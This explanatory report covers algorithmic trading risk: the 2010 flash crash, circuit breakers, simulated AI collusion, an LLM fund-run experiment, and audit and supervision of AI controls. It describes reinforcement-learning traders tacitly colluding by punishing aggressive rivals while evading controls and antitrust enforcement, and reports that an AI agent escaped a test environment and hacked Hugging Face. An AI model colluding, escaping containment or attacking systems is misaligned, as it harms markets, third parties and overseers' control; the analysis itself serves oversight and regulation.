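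Their account starts at 2:32 p.m., when prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. To protect its shares against further falls, an investment firm set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The official summary, reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), values the sale at $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

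High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts. They normally hold only small positions, so they soon began selling the contracts, often to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Its rule called for selling 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 were traded, and 9,000 after a minute in which 100,000 were traded. It finished the sale in about 20 minutes, whereas the firm using it had once needed more than five hours to sell as many.

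At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

A second crisis was developing in individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving fast, and staff had to decide whether the prices were real before resuming trading. Some market makers offered worse prices and others withdrew. In some shares, the only remaining orders were ones that market makers had never expected anyone to accept, at prices as low as a cent or as high as $100,000. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades.

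No program in this account malfunctioned. The selling algorithm followed its instructions, and the firms' automatic pauses worked as designed. The instructions were unwise, and a price limit in the algorithm would probably have slowed the sale. But the seller's tests would hardly have revealed how much of the trading volume would come from other programs trading the same contracts among themselves.

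People still disagree about how much the sale mattered. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that about 250 firms traded the contract between 2 and 3 p.m. The futures exchange's operator objected that the seller accounted for less than 9% of the volume while it was trading, and that it sold more than half of its contracts after prices had started to rise. Both points are fair, but they are compatible with the official account, because a steady seller who ignores the price can use up the available buyers without dominating the volume.

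High-frequency traders are the other main suspects. Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the futures regulator, and three co-authors found that these firms traded in much the same way during the crash as on the days before it. This suggests they didn't start the crash, but their ordinary trading could still have made it worse.

In 2015 American prosecutors added a third explanation. They charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London, with trying to push the price down by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. He had done this for much of the day of the crash, but also on many other days when the market didn't crash, so his orders were probably at most one contributing cause. The official report had not mentioned him, which is a reason to be cautious about anyone who claims to identify the cause of a crash while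 it is happening.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a trading halt or price limit that a trading venue applies to everyone. US stock markets have one kind for individual stocks and another for the whole market.

| What it covers | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A large company's share, above $3 | A price 5% from the average of the last five minutes | No trades beyond that price, and a five-minute pause if the market stays there for 15 seconds |
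| Most other shares above $3 | A price 10% from that average | The same |
| Whole market, Level 1 | The S&P 500 is 7% below the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | A halt of at least 15 minutes |
| Whole market, Level 2 | 13% below, before 3:25 p.m. | A halt of at least 15 minutes |
| Whole market, Level 3 | 20% below, at any time | No more trading that day |

Price limits on individual large companies' shares are twice as wide in the last 25 minutes of the day, according to *Stock market circuit breakers*, an SEC page for investors. NYSE's *MWCB FAQ* lists the thresholds for market-wide halts. The SEC says Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each occur only once a day.

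The rules in force in 2010 halted the market only if the Dow fell 10%, so they were not triggered. At its lowest point, the S&P 500 was about 8.6% below its previous close, which would trigger Level 1 today. The limits on single shares, which regulators introduced after the crash, would also have prevented trades at a cent.

The five-second pause in the futures market is the most striking evidence for circuit breakers, because the price began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed. But this is a single case, and buyers might have returned anyway. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the index fell far enough to trigger Level 1 on four days and never reached Level 2. An industry review concluded that the halts had calmed the market, though the exchanges that operate them took part in the review. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had been halted.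 The halts may still have worked, since they are meant to give traders time to find buyers and check the news, and the news was bad.

Three of those halts came within minutes of the opening. In IFLR's *PRIMER*, the finance professor James Angel calls most of the halts "totally unnecessary", because traders had been watching overnight prices and already knew roughly where the market would open. But index futures have their own overnight limit, now 7% according to NBC Miami, which may stop overnight prices from falling as far as traders would have pushed them.

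A more serious objection is that a halt may cause the fall it is meant to stop. A fund that needs cash by the evening has a reason to sell when the index is down 6.5%, because another half a point would leave it unable to trade. If many funds do this, their sales trigger the halt. China's experience supports the objection. Its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt at 5% and a full closure at 7% on 4 January 2016. Three days later the market fell by 5%, halted, reopened, and was down 7% within about two minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. The Chinese currency had also weakened that morning, so investors had other reasons to sell. The narrow gap between the thresholds was probably a large part of the problem. The American gap of six points leaves more room for prices to fall before the next halt.

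Halting single shares can also disrupt the shares that still trade. On 24 August 2015, American markets paused trading in this way 1,278 times. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders couldn't buy the funds and sell those shares to profit from the difference. Automated strategies that depend on comparing two prices will have the same trouble whenever one is missing.

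### Traders that learn not to compete

Trading programs could also affect each other in a way that, unlike a crash, leaves prices looking calm. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates two trading programs that both know, in each period, what an asset will be worth at the period's end. A larger order would earn more if the price stayed the same, but it moves the price towards the asset's true value, which reduces the profit for both programs. Their combined profit would be highest if both traded modestly, but each could gain in the short run by trading more while the other holds back. This incentive normally keeps markets competitive.

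The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a score for every possible order in every situation. After each trade, it updates the relevant score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

The researchers set α, the weight on new experience, to 0.01, and ρ, the weight on the future, to 0.95. Each program usually places the order with the highest score but sometimes places a random one, less often as training continues. It receives the last price and the last true value, but not the other program's orders. The simulated market also contains investors who ignore the news, a trader who buys and sells at random, and a market maker. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, ending each one once neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

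When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the programs earned about 10% more than they would have under competition, roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could earn. The researchers then disturbed the price with a surprise order. A tiny order had no effect. After larger ones, both programs traded aggressively in the next period, less aggressively in the one after, and then returned to modest orders. In effect, they had learned to punish a rival for trading too aggressively. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that this mechanism produced it.

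When there was a lot of random trading, the price revealed too little for punishment to work, but profits were still above the competitive level. A program that placed a large order sometimes lost heavily through bad luck. It then gave large orders a low score and rarely tried them again, so the mistaken score was never corrected. Both programs ended up trading modestly. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices reflected less of the available information, and other traders found it more expensive to trade.

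Real markets are very different from this experiment. They have far more than two informed traders, and the extra profit shrank when the researchers added more. Nobody in a real market knows exactly what a share will be worth. Training also took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second during market hours, that would be more than three years at the low end and more than 8,000 at the high end, and the market would have changed long before then. Firms can train in simulators instead, but a program that has learned to cooperate with simulated rivals may not do so with real ones. Newer methods might need less time. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites work by Frick in which programs that set product prices reached high prices after much shorter training.

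Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. He has a point about the word, but the behaviour costs other traders the same amount whatever it is called. The lack of an agreement also matters legally, because American antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent. Dou and colleagues therefore think the behaviour largely escapes enforcement.

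Ordinary controls would not find it either. Every order is modest and within the limits, and a validator who tests one firm's program sees a profitable strategy with little risk. Detecting the problem would require knowing how the programs would have traded if they had been competing, which nobody can observe in a real market. A regulator could perhaps put several firms' programs into one simulation and check whether they punish aggressive trading, as the researchers did.

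### Thirty investors and one fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in 2026, studied a run on an investment fund. Of the fund's 50 investors, 30 have to choose between taking out $1 now and staying. (The other 20 always stay.) To pay out $1, the fund has to sell assets worth $1.25, so every withdrawal hurts those who remain. An investor who stays receives

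2 × θ × (50 − 1.25 × W) ÷ (50 − W)

where W is the number of others who leave and θ, between 0.4 and 1 in the experiment, measures the health of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody leaves but only about $0.79 if the 29 other active investors do. Below 0.5 everyone should leave, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do.

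The researchers filled the 30 places first with Q-learning programs and then with 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's language model R1-0528. The Q-learning programs all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The copies of the language model received identical instructions, but some left and others stayed when θ was in the middle range. Their written reasoning contained different predictions about what the other copies would do.

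The researchers then changed the payoff so that θ became the chance that the fund's investments would pay off at all. If the investments failed, those who stayed got nothing. The average payoff was unchanged, and the language models behaved as before. But the Q-learning programs now all fled at values of θ up to roughly 0.85, even where staying was clearly better.

A run of losses can teach a program to leave even when staying pays more on average. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth an average of $1.60 if nobody leaves. The programs gave new experience a weight of 0.1, so each total loss cuts a program's score for staying by 10%. Five losses in a row reduce it from 1.60 to 0.94, below the certain $1 from leaving. The chance of five in a row is only 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, but training lasted 500,000 rounds, so a streak was almost certain. After that, the program stays only in its increasingly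 rare experiments, so it has few chances to correct its score. When some programs leave, staying also becomes worse for the others.

These results suggest that sharing a model does not always make systems behave identically. Thirty copies of one language model disagreed on a question without a clear answer, while separately trained Q-learning programs rushed to do the same thing. But language models can also react alike when the prompt points clearly in one direction, as when the three models sold everything in response to a fake headline. In the fund experiment, giving each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ made their reasoning more alike, and their decisions then came close to what economic theory predicts.

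This experiment is even simpler than the trading simulation. The language models made one decision, with the payoff formula in the prompt and no news, falling prices or worried customers. The researchers did not mix the two types of investor. DeepSeek released this model in May 2025, and fewer copies of it chose to leave when the researchers removed every reference to a fund. The experiment is a poor guide to how often real funds would suffer runs, but it gives regulators a good reason to ask investors which kinds of AI they use. Anand and colleagues recommend collecting this information and having circuit breakers that work whatever kind of AI is trading.

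### Could a regulator stop every faulty AI at once?

In an April letter to MPs, the Bank of England denied that it was waiting to see what happened and said it was testing for herding that could amplify a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It has also joined the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, in a project run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June, and its page listed no results.

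In her speech, Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need a guardrail that would limit or stop trading market-wide "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She did not propose a design. Existing circuit breakers respond only to prices. A stop aimed at faulty AI would require establishing that AI was trading, that it was faulty, and that it was causing the fall.

Regulators would find it difficult to tell which AI model is behind a trade. Firms in the EU and the UK already report which algorithm decided on or executed a trade, but the identification code they report doesn't show which model the algorithm uses. Regulators would need an up-to-date register that linked each algorithm to its model and version. The register would still miss a human trader who does whatever a chatbot recommends.

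Telling a faulty model from a correct one is even harder. If agents all sell a bank's shares within a minute, they may have misread the same report, or the bank may be failing. Most of a detector's alarms would also be false, as with the program that monitored an agent's payments. If faulty AI causes one in 50 steep price falls, and the detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others, almost three quarters of its alarms are false. Each false alarm could halt the market unnecessarily.

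No one is well placed to decide when to stop the systems. A trading firm sees only its own orders, and an exchange sees only its own market. The AI supplier may see a surge of similar requests but not the trades that follow. Regulators can combine the records, but most of the data may not reach the American database of share orders until 8 a.m. the next day. The investigation of the 2010 flash crash took almost five months and missed the trader Navinder Sarao. An official could act on a suspicion, but a British order wouldn't stop the same model from trading in New York.

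Stopping AI agents in a falling market can end the fall or make it worse, depending on how much of the buying and selling they do. Investors might be trying to sell $10 billion of shares an hour while others are willing to buy $8 billion. If AI agents account for $6 billion of the selling and $2 billion of the buying, stopping them leaves $4 billion of sales and $6 billion of purchases, and the fall should end. If they account for $6 billion of each, stopping them leaves $4 billion of sales and only $2 billion of purchases. Buyers could then take half of what sellers offer, compared with 80% before. Firms whose agents had completed only one side of a hedge would also be left without the other side.

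Halting trading for everyone avoids most of these problems because it stops buyers and sellers at the same time and doesn't require anyone to identify a culprit. It makes more sense to keep ordinary circuit breakers as the automatic response and use a register of models when a supplier discovers a serious fault in one version. The exchanges could then tell the firms that use that version to withdraw it in stages, starting with the agents that are selling.

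## Who checks that the controls work, and how much can a check prove?

A register of AI models would help exchanges in a crisis only if the firms' entries were correct. A firm that has lost track of which model its algorithm uses will report the wrong one in good faith, so somebody independent has to check the entries. Order limits, approvals and kill switches also need independent checks, because they can exist in a policy document for years before anyone finds out whether they work.

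### Who examines what

| Who checks | What they examine | Who normally sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Any control in the firm, chosen by risk | The board and senior managers |
| External auditor | The accounts, and controls over financial reporting | Investors and the public |
| A service provider's auditor | The provider's controls that affect its customers' accounts | The provider's customers and their auditors |
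| Supervisor | Compliance with financial regulation, and whether the firm is sound | The firm, unless the supervisor publishes a penalty |

Internal auditors have the most freedom to choose what they examine, but a team of twenty can't cover all of a large bank every year. It may look at a particular trading desk only once in three years.

In the United States, section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the external auditor also gives an opinion. Both look for material weaknesses, which are flaws that leave a reasonable possibility of a serious error in the accounts. A correctly recorded trading loss is not such an error, so a firm could lose as much as Knight did and still have sound controls over its financial reporting. JPMorgan did report a material weakness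 in 2012, after lowering its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million, but the weakness concerned how its London office valued its positions, not how large they were. The auditor's opinion also covers the controls only as they stood on the last day of the financial year, so a company has time to repair a control that failed earlier in the year.

A pension fund's custodian runs many of the controls over the fund's records. The custodian can't let every customer's auditor inspect its systems, so it hires one auditor to write a SOC 1 report for all of them. The fund should check what the report leaves out. The custodian's controls may depend on the fund reporting when an employee with authority to give instructions has left. If the fund forgets, those controls won't stop the former employee from giving instructions. The report may also exclude the custodian's own suppliers. If the custodian's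 software uses another company's language model, the fund may have to look elsewhere for evidence about that company.

### A good design and a working control

SOC 1 reports come in two types. In a type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, usually six to twelve months.

An auditor tests a control's design by asking what could go wrong and whether the control would stop it. This often involves following one transaction from beginning to end. The auditor also tests how the control operates in practice by looking for evidence that it worked each time, such as a record of who approved a payment and when.

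A control can pass a test of design and fail a test of operation, or the reverse. The General Services Administration's weekly review of its software robots' logs was sensibly designed, but nobody carried it out. Citibank's three required approvals of the Revlon payment would have passed a test of operation, but the design was flawed because all three approvers relied on the same misleading screen.

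Auditors usually test far fewer examples of an automatic control than of a manual one. For a fixed order limit, two or three test orders may be enough, as long as the auditor also checks that nobody has changed the program since. This works because the program always gives the same answer to the same order, which an AI agent may not do.

### What 25 clean payments prove

Suppose an auditor picks 25 payments at random and finds the required second approval on all of them. If a share p of all payments lacks that approval, the chance of 25 clean results is (1 − p)²⁵. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

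p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 11.3%

The true rate of missing approvals may well be zero, but at 95% confidence, the auditor can't rule out that one payment in nine lacks its approval. The next table applies the same formula to larger samples.

| Payments tested, no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Missing approvals per million payments at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 113,000 |
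| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Dividing three by the number of payments gives nearly the same limit. If the auditor finds one failure among 60, the limit rises from 4.9% to 7.7%. Managers often say the failure was a one-off, and they may be right, but the auditor can't confirm that from the sample.

Auditors accept such small samples partly because they rarely rely on a single control. But a second control adds little if the same misunderstanding causes both to fail, as it did with Citibank's approvers.

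### The loss that isn't in the sample

A failure rate also doesn't measure the size of the losses. One control might fail on 5% of payments and lose $200 each time, which averages $10 per payment. Another might fail on only one in 100,000 payments but lose $900 million when it does, which averages $9,000 per payment. A sample of 60 payments has a 95% chance of including at least one $200 failure, but only about a 1 in 1,700 chance of including a $900 million failure. The auditor would therefore probably criticise the first control, though its losses are minor, and pass the second, which could bankrupt the firm.

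Software can avoid the sampling problem by testing every payment. If 40 payments in a million lack an approval, a sample of 60 will miss all of them 99.8% of the time, while a program that compares each payment with the approval record will list all 40. The program can also run every night, so the firm needn't wait for the annual audit. But it can check only what is in the records, and those don't show whether somebody read a payment before approving it.

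Testing everything also can't reveal a failure that hasn't happened yet. Knight's old Power Peg function was faulty from 2005, but nothing triggered it until August 2012. An auditor who examined every order the firm sent in those seven years would have found no sign of the fault.

To find such faults, testers have to create the conditions for them. They can submit an invoice an hour after somebody changes the supplier's bank details, or cut the connection just after a payment leaves and see whether the system sends the payment again. The results apply only to the kinds of error that the testers thought to test. If the controls stop all 40 test invoices with altered bank details, they probably miss fewer than 7% of such invoices, but the tester has learned nothing about payments in the wrong currency.

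Deliberate errors used in tests need their own controls. Knight's loss in 2011 came from test data that a desk kept using in real trading. An AI agent may also leave a test on its own. CNA reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A firm that tests a payment agent should make sure that no password the agent can reach works on a real account.

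### Ten British trading firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes how the regulator checked controls at ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The regulator read the firms' latest RTS 6 self-assessments and validation reports, then asked for more data and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many applied them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. Some firms sent small pilot trades to the market and examined them closely. Some hired external auditors to review their self-assessments, and these reviews often led to improvements. Some also searched for material changes to algorithms that staff hadn't classed as material. This check is particularly useful because a change wrongly classed as minor may skip the tests meant to catch its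 faults.

Many of the weaknesses were in the evidence. Some firms had poorly defined conformance testing procedures, which sometimes led to poor records. Others ran simulations without a written testing policy. Some policies were out of date, and some self-assessments left out whole subjects, such as IT outsourcing. In some cases, nobody had recorded who was responsible for the pre-trade controls.

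A firm that tests an algorithm thoroughly but keeps no record may be just as safe that day as one that keeps records. But outsiders can't tell whether it ran the test, and its own staff won't be able to compare next year's results with this year's.

Compliance staff at some firms also knew too little about the algorithms to challenge how they traded, and some had a weak understanding of the controls on them. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some had a limited understanding of how the vendor had developed the product. Tom Lewis, a trainee solicitor at the law firm Reed Smith, advises such firms to include bought algorithms in their own testing and surveillance.

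The FCA's finding on pre-trade controls is encouraging but limited. The FCA describes reading documents and meeting firms, but doesn't mention sending a faulty order to see whether a control would block it. The sample of ten firms is also small. Even if the regulator had chosen them at random, ten good results couldn't rule out inadequate controls at a quarter of all such firms. For most other findings, the FCA writes "some" or "many" firms without giving a number.

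According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, the regulator asked two firms for attestations. In an attestation, a senior person formally confirms that the firm has taken or will take a particular step. The regulator had made no further data requests since the review, but it replied only weeks after the review was published, so this is hardly evidence of neglect.

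An attestation gives a named person a strong reason to make sure the work gets done, and it costs the regulator very little. But it is still the firm's own statement, and Knight's chief executive had also signed a certificate about the firm's controls.

### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose a custodian's AI agent matches trades, and an auditor tests 25 of its decisions from across the year and finds no mistakes. If the supplier replaced the underlying model three times during the year, the auditor tested only about six decisions by each of the four versions. Six decisions without a mistake can't rule out a failure rate of 39%. The earlier results still provide some evidence, because a new version often behaves much like the old one, but the auditor would be assuming that it does without having tested it.

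Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which is called version pinning. The custodian can then choose when to switch versions, and can test the new one first. Pinning works only until the supplier retires the old version, and the agent's instructions and tools can still change in the meantime.

An unchanged agent can answer the same question differently each time. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and turning the randomness off doesn't always make the answers identical. An agent that mishandles a certain invoice 10% of the time will pass one test with that invoice 90% of the time, ten in a row 35% of the time, and thirty in a row 4% of the time. The Financial Stability Board's June draft describes an institution that ran the same query several times, hours or days apart, to see whether the output stayed similar. It decided to keep using the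 system, but with a person reviewing every output.

When a firm reruns its test cases after an update, it should compare the results case by case, not just the totals. Even if both versions handle 980 of 1,000 invoices correctly, the new version may have corrected 15 of the old mistakes and introduced 15 others, perhaps on invoices that the firm had stopped checking because the old version never got them wrong.

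Tests are worth running only if a bad result can stop a project. In one of the Board's case studies, a large bank expected a new machine-learning model to outperform the existing non-AI model in its trading business. It didn't do so consistently, and its training data didn't represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

GFMA states that most language models its industry uses come from a few providers that share neither their training data nor their test methods. GFMA represents the buyers, who want suppliers to take more of the responsibility, but the Board's draft also reports that banks have limited insight into the systems they buy. A bank that can't inspect a model's training data can't tell whether the model did well on a published test because the answers were in that data. It can write its own test cases from unpublished records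 and keep them from the supplier as far as possible.

### What an audit clause can and can't do

The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends contracts with suppliers that give a firm rights to information, access and audit. Firms can use independent auditors or share the cost through a pooled audit. Some international banks also require suppliers to announce changes, and these banks check release notes for new AI features they haven't approved.

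GFMA objects that banks may lack the bargaining power to obtain such terms from AI companies. This is plausible for a small bank that buys a standard service from one of the largest suppliers. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) strengthens the bank's position. Since January 2025, it has required audit rights in contracts for technology services that support critical or important functions.

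An auditor who visits the model's supplier can check whether it warns customers before changing a model, and whether customers who pinned a version receive it. The visit won't show whether the agent reads this bank's invoices correctly, because that also depends on the bank's data and instructions. Certificates have a similar limit. For example, a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI, not how often a particular agent pays the wrong supplier.

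If a bank can't get enough information, the Board's draft suggests more testing, closer human oversight or restricting the system to less important work. If these steps don't reduce the risk enough, the bank may decide not to use the product. GFMA argues that firms also need to monitor agents continuously after launch. It adds that suppliers often have their own logging and control tools, so a bank may have to build separate monitoring for each one.

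### What supervisors ask, and what the public learns

On 25 May 2026, IOSCO, the organisation of securities regulators, published a toolkit to help supervisors know what to ask about AI systems. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes its three layers. The first outlines areas that may need attention. The second offers more detailed tools, including sample questions for firms, covering governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting. The third suggests indicators of how firms use AI and ways to collect them, such as surveys and on-site inspections.

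IOSCO's AI supervisory toolkit covers systems from older machine learning to AI agents, but it isn't binding. A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) adds that the toolkit complements national frameworks rather than replacing them. It could be most useful to a small regulator that has never examined an AI agent and would otherwise have to write its own questions.

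Supervisors' questions to firms don't produce public evidence on failures, because the firms give their answers to the supervisor. IOSCO is reviewing how the industry handles governance, disclosure, recordkeeping and reporting, and invited anyone interested to answer a survey by 26 June, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). The review may show what firms say they do, but it is unlikely to show how often their controls fail.

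DORA requires financial firms to report major technology incidents to their national authority. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notice, and a final one within another month. To count as major, an incident must affect a critical service and either involve a successful break-in or pass at least two of several thresholds, such as €100,000 in costs and losses.

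If an agent sends €980,000 to the wrong accounts while every system is running normally, the firm could argue that no reportable technology incident occurred. DORA defines incidents in payment services more broadly, which might cover the mistake, but a firm that would rather not report it could dispute that.

The individual reports are confidential. European authorities must report the number, nature and cost of major incidents each year, but only as anonymous totals. These could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which control failed at which bank. They may not show the role of AI either, because the standard form groups causes broadly, with categories such as system failure, process failure and human error, and an agent's mistake could fit any of these three. GFMA has asked for clearer categories of AI incident, such as model drift (a model becoming less accurate as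 conditions change) and hidden instructions in a prompt, and for an explanation of how these relate to existing reporting duties.

Most of the detailed public evidence on failures therefore still comes from penalties, court cases and official inquiries. It arrives late, more than a year after the event for Knight and two years for Citigroup's London basket. It also covers mainly failures large or harmful enough to reach a regulator or a court, so nobody can use it to calculate how often such systems fail. European authorities could improve on this fairly easily by asking on the incident form whether an AI system chose the action that went wrong, and publishing the number of such cases each year.
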